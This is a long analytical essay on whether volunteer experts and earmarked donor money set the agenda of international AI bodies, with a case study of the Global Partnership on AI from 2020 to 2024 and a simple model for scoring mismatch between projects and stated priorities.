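# Do Volunteers and Earmarked Money Set the Agenda of International AI Bodies?

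## How international bodies choose their work, and how to test what drives the choice

Governments set up intergovernmental bodies, which are organisations whose members are states, to do things jointly, such as assessing climate science, vaccinating people or running a lending programme. Several of these bodies now work on artificial intelligence. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which dates from June 2020, brings governments and experts together for applied projects, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. These bodies publish priorities, but much of what they produce depends on unpaid specialists and on which projects governments agree to fund.

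A body's finished work may therefore reflect what its members agreed was important, or what somebody was willing to write and somebody else was willing to fund. The same ambiguity exists at older organisations, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, which researchers have had longer to study.

### Members, staff, experts and donors

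The members are governments, which meet as a council or assembly to approve the body's stated priorities (the topics they have formally agreed it should work on) and its programme of work (the list of projects and outputs for a given period). The secretariat is the paid staff who run the body from day to day. Expert groups do much of the substantive work, and many of the people in them are volunteer experts, whom the body does not pay, though a university, company or ministry may well be paying their salaries. Some bodies also have separate offices to help the experts. GPAI has had expert support centres, which host countries fund, and the IPCC has technical support units, whose staff organise the writing of its reports.

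Donors supply money beyond what membership requires. Most of them are member governments, so the same ministry may both vote on the priorities and negotiate a grant.

International bodies receive several kinds of support. Assessed contributions are compulsory membership dues set by a formula. Voluntary contributions are money that a government or other donor chooses to give beyond any dues it owes. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies, bases its dues on the size of each member's economy and lets countries add voluntary contributions towards outputs in its programme of work. Core funding is money from dues or gifts that the body may spend on any part of its approved programme. Earmarked funding is money that the donor restricts to a named topic, place or project. In-kind contributions are services given in place of money, such as staff time, office space or meetings.

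Most voluntary contributions are earmarked, but some are not. In 2021 UN agencies received $40 billion in earmarked contributions and $6.8 billion in voluntary contributions without an earmark, according to the aid news organisation Devex. A trust fund, a separate account with its own rules, may hold either sort. The World Bank's trust funds are mostly earmarked, while the IPCC's trust fund pays for its general programme.

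Dues are also compulsory only to a degree. According to Hendra (2026), the United States owes the UN's regular budget $2.036 billion, and a diplomatic note indicated that it would pay a significant portion of its 2026 dues if the Secretary-General met certain conditions. A large member that pays late and attaches conditions can use its dues to gain some of the leverage that other governments get from earmarks.

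### One project, from proposal to publication

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) describe the stages of a project in enough detail to trace an example. GPAI has since merged with the OECD's AI work and replaced these rules; GPAI (2024) proposed a new Council, Plenary and Steering Group. Suppose some experts wanted to study the use of AI in flood warnings.

Their idea first had to fit a theme. Each year the experts suggested themes, the government due to chair GPAI next turned them into a proposal, and ministers approved the result. A working group of experts could then propose the flood project. A steering committee, with six seats for governments and six for experts, built the annual work plan from such proposals, and an Executive Council of all member governments approved it.

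The project was now official, but nobody had started work on it. The working group had to find at least three experts to serve as project leads, and GPAI paid its experts no fee. GPAI estimated that ordinary membership of a working group took about six to eight hours a month, and leading a project presumably took more. Without willing leads, the flood study would have stopped at this stage, however high its priority.

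A project also needed money. The rules provided for a common pool of seed funding, once the Executive Council had worked out procedures for it. Otherwise, governments or other contributors could support an approved project individually, in cash or in kind. If the support was significant, the support centre handling it had to tell the Executive Council in advance, and any one member could stop the collaboration by objecting. A project with committed leads but no funding might still have produced a short report, written in the leads' spare time. It could hardly have produced a flood dataset or a working tool. Lack of money can therefore limit what a project produces as well as end it, and a list of project titles will not show which projects were limited in this way.

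The volunteers also had influence at the end of a project. Governments could comment on drafts, and the whole body of experts reviewed the output before it went to the council, but every project lead had to approve it. A lead who lost interest halfway through could therefore hold up publication.

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) records trouble with both volunteers and funding. Climate change was one of four priorities that the member governments had identified. GPAI planned a workshop in Montreal that September to design future projects, with two tracks on generative AI and one on climate, but cancelled the climate track because too few participants were interested. GPAI's existing climate project continued, and a new climate proposal still made the list of ideas for 2024. The new proposals needed more money than Canada and France provided each year, so the report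 invited other members to "adopt" them. Once a member had adopted a proposal, GPAI would issue an open call for experts, so the funder would be in place before the volunteers.

The present arrangement still mixes the two. *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* describes expert-led projects for 2026 and an "incubator" that develops some of them with governments and sponsoring organisations. Volunteers also do this kind of work outside intergovernmental bodies. The Global Network Initiative describes volunteer working groups that meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027 to draft proposals for a UN dialogue on AI and a summit in Geneva.

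### Principals, agents and suppliers

Political scientists often treat governments as principals and the international body as their agent. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues define delegation as a conditional grant of authority, limited in time or scope. An actor is a principal only if it can both grant that authority and revoke it. Governments delegate because a specialised staff can do some things better, but they then risk agency slack, which is independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. The agent may shirk, making less effort than it should, or it may shift policy towards its own preferences.

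Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is the leeway a principal deliberately grants by setting a goal and leaving the means open. Autonomy is the room for manoeuvre that remains after the principal has put its controls in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

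Donors of core funding pool their money and control it collectively, which dilutes the influence of each (Reinsberg and Siauwijaya, 2023). An earmark is closer to a private contract with one donor. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) argue that earmarking attracts donors because they can use the body's expertise and keep their say over the purpose. They connect the growth of earmarking with the end of the Cold War, after which donors' aims diverged and parliaments and auditors wanted results they could trace to their own country's money. The organisations had reasons to accept earmarks, since they were short of funds and competing with one another.

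If this account is right, the governments that earmark most should be those whose wishes differ most from what the body already does. *The Proliferation of Multilateral Funds* (Hug, Michaelowa and colleagues, 2014) reports support for this at the World Bank, where donors whose priorities were less like the Bank's own grant-making relied more heavily on trust funds.

The theory explains less about outsiders. Under the strict definition that Hawkins and colleagues prefer, campaign donors influence legislators but are not their principals, because only voters can grant or revoke their mandate. By the same reasoning, a foundation that pays for a project in a body it does not govern is a third party, however much it pays, and a professor who leads the project unpaid is not a principal either.

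Resource-dependence theory handles both of them more easily, because it starts from whoever supplies what the organisation needs. Its founding statement is Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). As *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) summarises the theory, an organisation's surroundings consist of other organisations with their own interests, which gain power over it when they control resources it cannot do without. The paper traces the underlying idea of power to earlier work on social exchange. A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. B depends on A to the same extent, and A can also depend on B. The resource may be money, equipment, information or legitimacy.

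On this view, a volunteer can have leverage without giving money. If only a few people could lead the flood study, one who is willing to do it will have a good deal of say over what it covers. The number of suppliers matters too. The United States provided 30.6% of the UN system's revenue in 2024 and Germany 10.2%, Devex reports, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers this reliance on a few governments a deeper problem than earmarking itself. Suppliers also want incompatible things, so a body with many donors who disagree may have more freedom than a body with one generous donor. Pfeffer and Salancik stressed these incompatible demands, but later users of the theory tended to leave them out.

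The theory's record is a reason for some caution. Wry and colleagues reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited the book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it as a formality. Pfeffer himself had complained that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Narrower hypotheses about mergers, alliances and boards of directors have mostly held up, but they are largely about companies. The WHO relies heavily on voluntary contributions, but whether and how this affects its choice of work needs separate evidence.

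The two theories also call for different evidence. If donors steer through contracts, the terms of their grants should show it, but if dependence is enough by itself, staff may favour a donor who has asked for nothing. *Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations* (Reinsberg, 2017) draws on 75 interviews with World Bank staff and donor representatives and reports some of both. Donors widely shaped a fund's priorities when they designed it, which Reinsberg calls programmatic influence. Operational influence, over day-to-day matters such as the choice of individual projects, was less common. But one programme manager described how a selection committee might prefer a project in a country the donors knew well, because the donors would be more critical of the alternative. Reinsberg calls this anticipatory obedience. Grant agreements don't record it, so an inquiry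 based only on them will tend to underestimate donors' influence.

### A model of the project list

The two points at which the flood study could fail suggest a simple model. For each topic *i*:

expected projects on *i* = proposals on *i* × chance of a volunteer lead × chance of funding

Dividing each topic's expected projects by the total gives its share of the work. The next step is to compare these shares with the shares that the topics would have if the work followed the stated priorities:

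mismatch score = ½ × the sum over all topics of |actual share − stated share|

Halving the sum corrects for counting each misplaced project twice, once as an excess in one topic and once as a shortfall in another. The score is then the share of the work that would have to move to a different topic to match the priorities, so a score of 0 is a perfect match.

Here is an invented body with four topics of equal priority and three proposals on each.

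| Topic | Proposals | Chance of a volunteer lead | Chance of funding | Expected projects | Share of work | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 60% | 25% |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 20% | 25% |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20% | 25% |
| D | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 25% |

Twelve proposals yield three projects on average. Topic A is 35 percentage points above its stated share, B and C are each 5 points below, and D is 25 points below. These gaps total 70 points, and half of that gives a score of 0.35. About a third of the work would have to move to another topic to match the stated shares, although the members ranked the topics equally, the experts proposed equally across them, and nobody intended a distortion. B and C have the same output for different reasons, B because it lacks money and C partly because it lacks people, and nobody could see that difference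 from the finished projects alone.

If core funding pays for everything, every funding chance becomes 1. The expected projects rise to 2.4, 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6, or about 36, 36, 18 and 9% of the total. Output more than doubles, but the score falls only to about 0.23 because the volunteers are as unevenly spread as before. If instead every proposal has a volunteer and funding stays the same, the score is 0.33, a smaller improvement. With other invented numbers, the volunteers would be the bigger problem. Which change works better in a real body depends on its actual chances of finding volunteers and funding, which have to be measured.

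Multiplying the two chances assumes that they are independent within each topic, so that a proposal with a lead is no more likely to find money than one without. This is doubtful, because a ministry may pay for a project when a famous scientist has agreed to lead it. The influence can also run from money to volunteers, as in GPAI's plan for adopted proposals in 2023, where the payer came first. If the chances are not independent, the last term should be the chance of funding *given that* the proposal has a lead. If money and volunteers went to the same proposals as far as the numbers in the table allow, the body would expect 4.2 projects and a score of 0.32, which is rather more work than under independence, with much the same imbalance.

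Funders and volunteers may also favour the same *topics*, which affects the balance more. Swapping the funding chances of B and C, so that funding is most likely where volunteers are most plentiful, raises the score from 0.35 to 0.41. Fully reversing the order, so that funding is most likely where volunteers are scarcest, lowers it to 0.25. A fashionable topic that attracts both groups will take up much of the list even if each group's preference is fairly mild.

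Applying the score to a real body takes some judgement. Priorities rarely come with weights, so treating them as equal is an assumption. A project can also serve two priorities. For example, GPAI listed its 2023 project on AI for small farming businesses under both "resilient society" and "climate change". A body with few projects will also tend to show some mismatch by chance. If twelve projects were assigned at random to four equally likely topics, the score would average about 0.19, and with 25 projects it would average about 0.14. A small body's mismatch therefore needs explaining only if the score is well above that range or the same pattern lasts several years.

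### Offsetting

A body with enough core funding can counteract its donors' influence by offsetting, which means moving core funding away from topics that earmarked funding already covers.

Suppose the body has 40 units of core funding for four equal topics and a donor adds 20 units earmarked for the first. If the body keeps its core funding at 10 units a topic, the first topic has 30 of the 60 units and the others have 10 each. The score is 0.25. If the body offsets the donation as much as possible, it divides all 40 core units equally among the other three topics. The first topic then has 20 units, the others have about 13.3 each, and the score drops to about 0.08. The score cannot reach zero, because an equal share of the 60 units is 15 and the donor has already given the first topic 20.

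The score measures shares rather than amounts, so it cannot show on its own whether an earmark has done any harm. Without offsetting, the three other topics still have the 10 units they had before the donor arrived, and have lost ground only relative to the favoured topic. They lose money as well if donors pay for their earmarks by cutting core funding. Heinzel and colleagues find that core funding of development organisations has been largely stable since 1990, while earmarked funding grew from almost nothing to about half of the total, and conclude that earmarks mainly add to core money. Hug and colleagues, however, describe a formal model in which the mere possibility of earmarking lowers core contributions. Both can be true, because stable core funding does not show how much donors would have given to core budgets if they had been unable to earmark.

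Offsetting does little when earmarks dominate the budget, because a body can only move the money it controls. If the topics are equal and all the earmarks go to one of them, offsetting can lower the score by at most the core share of the budget divided by the number of topics, which was 0.17 in the example. Core contributions made up only 18.8% of the $45.6 billion the UN's development agencies received in 2023, according to ECOSOC's *Key Messages from the 2025 Report on Funding* (2025), a summary for the UN's Economic and Social Council. With that proportion in the four-topic example, the score would be about 0.61 without offsetting and 0.56 with it. Real donors spread their earmarks over many topics, so the real imbalance is likely to be smaller, but the agencies would still have less than a fifth of the money to correct it with.

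Offsetting has drawbacks even when it works. The donor gave 20 units but got only 10 more units of work on its topic, and may feel cheated if it notices. The topic now has no core funding, so if the donor leaves, all work on it stops until the body moves money back. World Bank staff raised a related worry with Reinsberg, that trust funds easily replace the Bank's own administrative budget, which it can spend at its discretion. Moving money also won't produce a volunteer for topic D.

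### Telling influence from coincidence

A mismatch score describes a list of projects but does not identify a cause. The score can be high even if no donor tried to steer the work, and it can be zero even if donors had complete control, since they may have chosen the priorities in the first place. Each case therefore needs other kinds of evidence, and three questions about the choice of topics are worth asking. Donors may also make work slower, more expensive or worse without changing its topic, but that is a separate effect.

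One test is whether the priority came before the money. If members adopted a topic and donors paid for it the following year, the priority may have attracted the funding. If a donor made its offer first and the topic appeared in the next list of priorities, the offer probably drove the choice. The comparison has to cover a fairly long period. One adviser at the World Bank told Reinsberg that trust-fund priorities reflected what donor politicians had been talking about five years earlier. Published dates can also mislead about who had the idea, because donors and staff talk before they write anything down. A significant share of the World Bank's trust-funded initiatives began with the Bank's own staff, who then worked with a donor.

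One test is whether the work changed when a funder or a volunteer left. This is the nearest thing to an experiment at most bodies, and it is most informative when the reason for leaving had nothing to do with the work, such as an election at home or a lead author's new job. If the topic then disappears from the programme, the body depended on that funder or volunteer. If the topic survives, the result is ambiguous, because the work may never have needed the donor, or the donor may have convinced the body to pay for it itself. For example, the Netherlands used a partnership programme at the World Bank to promote a focus on measurable results and some sectors new to the Bank, and ended the programme in the 2012 financial year on the grounds that it had achieved its aims.

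A change of government can serve the same purpose while the donor stays. Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* (2026) describes a study of earmarked funding from 37 wealthy donors between 1990 and 2020. The study found that far-right governments spent on average 30% less on international organisations than other governments did. They also divided the money differently, giving less to the UN's refugee agency and more to the International Organization for Migration. Within the refugee agency, they were much more likely to fund the return of migrants, which is not among its main objectives. UN organisations cannot accept money for projects that serve only certain nationalities or religions, and governments that wanted such projects tended to run them through their own aid programmes.

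Donors may have written the priorities themselves. Under GPAI's 2022 rules, the government next in line for the chair proposed the themes for its year. If that government also paid for projects, a good match between themes and projects would show only that it had been consistent. It is therefore useful to know who drafted the list and whether members that give little money managed to change it. The Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* argues that a small group of rich countries sets much of the agenda in a system that formally gives each country one vote. If so, the unequal influence might show in what gets funded long before it shows in what gets approved. Very broad priorities weaken both this test and the score. GPAI's "resilient society" ranged from disaster response to the productivity of small firms, and it is hard to think of an AI project that would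 not fit.

Some patterns that look like influence have other explanations. Experts volunteer for what they know, so a young field with few specialists will be short of project leads even if every donor wants the work done. Topics also differ in cost. One large dataset can cost as much as five reports, so a topic can have few projects but a large share of the spending. Donors also choose which organisations to fund. A donor that gives to the migration organisation because it already manages migration will appear to have shaped its agenda, even if the donor only chose an organisation whose agenda it liked. Finally, bodies divide the work among themselves. GPAI's rules invited the OECD to take part in every working group so that the two would not duplicate each other's work. A topic with no GPAI projects may therefore have had a team working on it at the OECD, which also housed GPAI's secretariat.

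## The Global Partnership on AI, 2020 to 2024

GPAI grew out of a plan by Canada and France to give AI its own version of the IPCC. In June 2018, just before a summit of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced plans for an International Panel on AI. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would produce analysis to "guide AI policy development" and the responsible adoption of AI, and would write reports at its members' request. The eight suggested themes included access to data, privacy, the adoption of AI, the future of work, and responsible AI and human rights, but not climate or health.

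By May 2019 Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). Canada and France planned to launch the panel at that year's G7 summit in Biarritz. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that the United States was the only G7 member to refuse to join, because White House officials feared that the group would harm American technology firms. It agreed to join in May 2020. In *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's uses of AI.

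*A new institution for governing AI* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, says the planned panel became a partnership because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. The United States also supported placing GPAI at the OECD and suggested the OECD's 2019 AI principles as its foundation. GPAI launched in June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union as members. It had 25 members by 2022 and 29 by October 2023, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

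### Who ran GPAI and who paid for it

Ministers from all the members met once a year as GPAI's council and had the final say. Their officials met three times a year as the Executive Council. In 2021 the steering committee had five government representatives and six from outside government, and the 2022 rules made the numbers equal.

The experts belonged to four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. CEIMIA, a centre in Montreal, supported the first two. Inria, France's national research institute for computer science, housed the Paris centre, which supported the other two. Montreal and Paris were still the only centres in October 2023, and Japan later added one in Tokyo.

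The secretariat at the OECD served the governments. Under GPAI's 2022 rules, it coordinated procedure across the partnership but had no role in the technical or substantive side of the experts' work. Experts who needed a researcher, a contract or a meeting room went to the centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris.

Canada and France therefore paid for most of the project work. Canada committed up to C$15 million over five years, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, when the other 14 members' contributions were still unknown. The headline of Research Money's *Ottawa and Quebec team up with $15-million investment to advance responsible AI* attributes the money to the federal and provincial governments together. Some of it seems to have come from a federal agency for regional development. Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*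 lists C$8,818,000 from that agency to a non-profit organisation for the operating costs of a new international AI body in Montreal between July 2020 and September 2025. The description fits CEIMIA. The grant averages about C$1.7 million a year and was tied to a city and an organisation, but not to any topic in AI.

Other members mainly paid for the secretariat. In its early years they did so by making voluntary contributions or lending staff (GPAI, 2021). The 2022 rules called for equal shares, but payments were still formally voluntary, and none of that money went to the centres.

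The volunteers gave less time than their number suggests. GPAI had about 150 experts in 2023. If each had given the expected six to eight hours a month, together they would have worked 10,800 to 14,400 hours a year, roughly as much as six to eight full-time employees. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022 lists 12 support staff at the two centres, so the hosts' paid staff may have worked as many hours as all the volunteers together. The comparison is rough, because some of the staff may have worked only part-time on GPAI and project leads presumably gave more than eight hours a month.

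### How projects got started

Formally, working groups proposed projects to the steering committee, which passed them to the Executive Council. For the 2023 work plan, the groups began collecting ideas in January 2022, and the council considered the result that November. The criteria included practical value, potential to expand and a response to the council's priorities. Projects began in quite different ways within these rules.

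A volunteer started the farming project. Spain nominated Inma Martinez, a technology specialist, as an expert in 2021, and she joined the working group on innovation. At a public session in October 2023, which Digital Watch's *GPAI* transcribes, Martinez called the farming project "the one I created when I joined" and said that she led it. The project went into the annual plan, although agriculture was not one of the council's priorities. In 2022 its team began a library of success stories, AI companies and public farm data, building on a web portal that colleagues had designed for small firms. Late that year the experts elected Martinez to chair the whole expert group, which also made her co-chair of the steering committee.

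In the climate project, the experts chose the topic and a government paid for part of it later. In 2021 they wrote a roadmap on AI and climate change and presented it at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The first recommendation they acted on was to create a shared collection of data for AI developers working on net-zero emissions. They built it with a British government department and the non-profit Centre for AI and Climate, and GPAI's 2022 report mentions "significant funding" from the United Kingdom. That money helped determine which of the roadmap's recommendations went furthest.

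The council's priorities had a more direct effect on a project about privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data without exposing it. The experts chose to demonstrate these methods on pandemic resilience and sustainable transport because health and climate were council priorities. GPAI's own seed money paid for the groundwork, and Singapore agreed to support the demonstrations.

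A government could also redirect the work by asking. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, American representatives asked Martinez, the chair of the experts, for a quick analysis of generative AI. In her letter introducing GPAI's 2023 expert report, she writes that they encouraged her to "pivot", and that the experts could respond because she had a direct relationship with one of the members. She brought together the centres and the co-chairs of the working groups in January 2023, and a town hall for governments and experts in May led to a proposal for a project on the safety of generative AI. Nothing in the letter suggests that the United States offered money for this.

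The available labour also affected how projects worked. To find out what AI was doing in workplaces, the future-of-work group recruited students, whom it called junior investigators, to interview companies alongside the experts. Together they collected 140 cases in more than 15 countries over three years. Students from India also built the first version of the group's "living lab", a website where workers could try out AI tools. These projects suited the partnership because it had little money and many professors.

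### The project list and the priorities

The 2022 expert report describes 13 projects and explains how each related to the GPAI council's three priorities at the time, which were climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights. The table shows which priorities the experts claimed each project addressed, any support they named from a government or public institution outside GPAI, and whether the project was still in the plan for 2024.

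| Project in 2022 | Working group | Centre | Council priority claimed | Outside public support named | In 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy for the environment | Responsible AI | Montreal | Climate | UK funding; City of Toulouse as partner | Yes |
| Social media governance | Responsible AI | Montreal | Human rights | None | Yes |
| Pandemic resilience | Responsible AI | Montreal | Health | None | No |
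| Drug discovery | Responsible AI | Montreal | Health | None | No |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Data governance | Montreal | Climate, health | Singapore as partner | No |
| Data institutions | Data governance | Montreal | Climate | UK as partner | No |
| Data justice | Data governance | Montreal | Human rights | UK as partner | No |
| Observation of AI at work | Future of work | Paris | None | None | No |
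| AI for fair work | Future of work | Paris | None | None | Yes |
| Living lab | Future of work | Paris | None | None | No |
| AI for small firms | Innovation | Paris | None | Technical help from AI Singapore | Yes |
| Intellectual property | Innovation | Paris | None | None | Yes |
| AI for farming | Innovation | Paris | None | None | Yes |

The reports do not name the leads of individual projects. Only Martinez can be matched to a project, and that match comes from her own remarks.

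The experts claimed a council priority for seven projects, all from the Montreal groups, and for none of the six from the Paris groups. For those six, they cited GPAI's general mission or principles such as inclusion and economic growth. The split probably reflects the groups' subjects, since health and climate fit much more easily into a group on responsible AI than into one on helping companies commercialise AI.

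The working groups explain the distribution of projects better than the priorities do. In 2022 the four groups had four, three, three and three projects, and the proposed plan for 2023 gave them five, four, five and four. Measured against equal shares for each group, the mismatch score is 0.06 in both years. Assigning projects to groups at random would produce an average score of 0.19 for 13 projects and 0.17 for 18. The even spread could come from an informal quota or from each group having time for only four or five projects. In either case, members had settled much of the programme when they created the groups.

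The groups look much like the Canadian and French themes of 2018, which included data, the adoption of AI, the future of work and responsible AI. This similarity is probably the clearest sign of the founders' influence on the choice of topics. It is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the other founding members agreed to the four groups, and these were standard subjects in AI policy at the time.

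The members gave the council's priorities no weights, so we can calculate only a minimum score against them. This is the share of projects that fall outside every priority, since those would have to move under any weighting. In 2022, six of the 13 projects fell outside, giving a minimum of 0.46. Japan then became chair and added a fourth priority, "resilient society". In their 2023 report, the experts filed the projects on small firms and intellectual property under the new priority, filed farming under both resilience and climate, and moved fair work to human rights. With these labels, the minimum for the same 13 projects falls to 0.15, although nobody had changed the projects themselves.

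The experts did something similar with the G7's Hiroshima process, an effort to agree on rules for advanced AI. When its list of concerns appeared in May 2023, they already had projects on some of them, and by October they had matched 18 "solutions" to the ten concerns. Some of the projects may well have been useful to the G7, but matching them to the concerns afterwards cannot show that the G7's priorities guided the work.

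The 2023 data also have gaps. The experts sorted 19 projects under the four priorities: nine under resilient society, seven under human rights, two under climate and two under health, with the farming project counted twice. Six of the 19 appear as new in the 2024 plan, so at most 13 were running in 2023. GPAI reported delivering 18 projects that year, which leaves at least five without a priority. The number of projects is also uncertain, because the proposed plan for 2023 mentions nine continuing projects and eight new ones but lists 18, and it omits pandemic resilience, which later appears among the year's projects.

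A meaningful score for the mismatch between GPAI's projects and its priorities would require the weights members gave each priority, a complete list of projects classified before the work began, and the money and hours spent on each one. Showing whether volunteers or money caused a mismatch would also require the rejected proposals and the reason for each rejection. The two reports contain none of this, so any single figure would mostly reflect how somebody had labelled the projects.

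Health was one of the council's priorities throughout. In 2022, two of the 13 projects were about health, and a third, on privacy-enhancing technologies, was partly about it. None of the three is in the 2024 plan. The closest project to health in that plan is a study of how generative AI will change professions, starting with doctors, which the experts had classified under resilient society. Some of the earlier work may have finished, but no proposed successor reached the list.

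Climate work lasted better, with two continuing projects and one new proposal in the plan. The volunteers alone can't be blamed for the cancelled climate track at the 2023 workshop, which was for government representatives as well as experts. The people who passed over climate may have included officials from the governments that had made it a priority.

Projects with outside support were not clearly more likely to continue. Two of the five projects with named public support in 2022 were in the 2024 plan, compared with four of the other eight. With so few projects, and no record of which ones ended on schedule, the difference means very little. Money may have mattered more for new projects, since 12 of the 25 projects in the 2024 plan were new and still awaiting funding.

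### How well the Brookings account holds up

Brookings published its account of GPAI's troubles in September 2024, two months after the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work. According to the article, Canada and France oversaw all the substantive work through their two centres, so other members felt little ownership. Foreign governments found it nearly impossible to give money to the centres. To attract members, the founders had implied that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind, and the uncertain budget led to frequent staff turnover.

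The author, Andrew Wyckoff, was in a good position to know, but he was also close to one of the parties. His CV, Brookings' *Andrew W. Wyckoff* (2023), shows that he directed the OECD's work on science and technology from July 2009 to July 2023, with 200 staff and two "hosted entities", one of which was GPAI. According to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*, he also oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI, which his article presents as one of the strengths of the merged body. The article praises the OECD throughout and presents the merger as the cure for GPAI's problems. Wyckoff's knowledge of the secretariat is valuable, but his judgement of who was at fault needs support from other sources.

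The article also dates two G7 presidencies a year too early, placing Canada's in 2017 and France's in 2018. Canada held the presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, as the Government of Canada's release confirms. The error does not affect the argument.

The claim about the two hosts is largely right, if "oversaw" means that they controlled the resources for the work. The centres' formal role was limited to operational and administrative help, and all members voted on the projects, but the centres had the staff, and Canada and France provided the basic project budget. People from the host countries were also prominent among the volunteers. Three of the eight working-group co-chairs in 2022 came from Canadian or French institutions, including both co-chairs for responsible AI, although the hosts were only two of 25 members. Each group elected its own co-chairs, so this may only reflect who was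 willing to serve.

The hosts also had national reasons for paying. The Canadian grant came from an agency focused on Quebec's economy, and CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) has a section on the centre's role as "a springboard for promoting Quebec and Canadian expertise". None of this shows that Canada or France steered GPAI towards particular topics or blocked others. Establishing that would require knowing how they divided the basic budget among the projects, and the expert reports do not give the amounts.

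The claim that governments could hardly pay the centres is harder to accept as it stands. The 2022 rules expressly allowed the centres to take money for projects. That year's report mentions British funding for climate data, but it does not name the recipient, and Britain may have paid a British partner directly. Governments may also have found it harder to pay the centre in Paris than the one in Montreal. Inria belongs to the French state, whereas CEIMIA appears to be a non-profit, which a foreign ministry could presumably fund more easily. The experts listed four examples of collaboration with member governments in 2022, three with Britain and one with Singapore, and all four were in groups that Montreal supported. This is consistent with Montreal being easier to fund, but Britain and Singapore may just have been more interested in those groups' subjects.

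Members tried to create another channel, a common pool of project money to be held at the OECD, which governments are used to paying. Eleven months after the 2022 rules provided for the pool, Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, still said it was "going to" add to the French and Canadian money, according to the Digital Watch transcript. This delay is better evidence for Wyckoff's general point than his claim about the centres is.

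Wyckoff is also right that GPAI expected little of its members. In 2021 it told prospective members that contributions would be voluntary, accepted loans of staff in place of money, and left experts to find funding for their own travel. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Canada's full commitment was C$3 million a year. It is unclear how much France and the secretariat added, so GPAI's total cannot be compared with his estimate.

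Wyckoff is the only source for the staff turnover. The 2022 report lists the centres' employees, but the 2023 report does not, so the two years can't be compared. His directorate housed the secretariat, so he probably saw people come and go there, but he may have known less about the centres.

The evidence suggests that the two hosts, Canada and France, influenced GPAI more than a broad group of earmarking donors did. Only one of the 13 projects in 2022 had named funding from a government other than the hosts, and the remaining support came as partnerships or technical help. Under resource-dependence theory, the experts needed Canada and France because nobody else offered comparable staff and money. The hosts had the most influence over how much GPAI could do and how it organised the work. Individual topics came from several sources, including a Spanish volunteer, a Japanese chair and an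 American request.

### The dispute over GPAI's mission

Wyckoff thinks a misunderstanding about GPAI's purpose was a deeper problem than money or structure. Many experts, he writes, joined believing they would recommend policies and take part in international policymaking. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy was for governments, and that GPAI should produce practical tools for carrying it out. In his account, this misunderstanding frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs.

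GPAI's own documents support his account of the disagreement. The 2018 mandate referred to guiding AI policy. Under the 2022 rules, GPAI was to work on applying AI and existing principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". In a report published the same month, the experts nevertheless made 12 recommendations to governments, including that they consider a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry, and that they widen the idea of data rights in data-protection law. In her foreword, Joanna Shields, who then chaired the experts, urged governments to "trust them, listen to them". A year later, Martinez described the mandate in the governments' terms, as finding solutions that go beyond policy.

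This helps explain why governments made little use of some of the work. A ministry that wanted a tool for small firms had little reason to read a paper on economic justice in data. The dispute explains less about the choice of topics, because an expert could approach health, climate or employment through either policy advice or a practical tool. It also does not explain the funding, since a body with a clear mission would still have needed someone to pay for its 12 new projects.

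But the two explanations may be connected. Governments that did not want GPAI to make policy had less reason to fund it, and experts without a budget could write recommendations far more easily than build software. It is hard to tell which came first. Experts' resignation letters, or meeting attendance over time, might show how much the dispute drove people away, but the annual reports include neither.

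The governments also set the agenda by narrowing the mission, an influence that would not show up in a list of topics. They could do this without earmarking money because they wrote the rules. In principal-agent theory, this means they reduced the discretion that the experts thought they had.

### What the experts and centres think they achieved

The experts disagree with Wyckoff about the outputs. In October 2023 Martinez cited a proposal that the makers of large AI models provide a way to detect text their models generate. She said experts had presented it in the European Parliament and the US Congress, and that it was going into amendments to the EU's AI Act. She also pointed to the portal for small firms, which was in testing in Singapore, France, Germany and Poland. The social media team reported that it had persuaded two international forums on violent extremism online to take up pilot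 projects on how recommendation systems affect users.

If the detection proposal did shape European law, it was a considerable success for a small group of volunteers. But that claim comes from the chair of the experts, and many other people were pressing legislators on the same subject in 2023. Records of who proposed the amendment would help settle the question. The portal would be easier to judge by counting the firms that used it, but GPAI's reports don't include that number.

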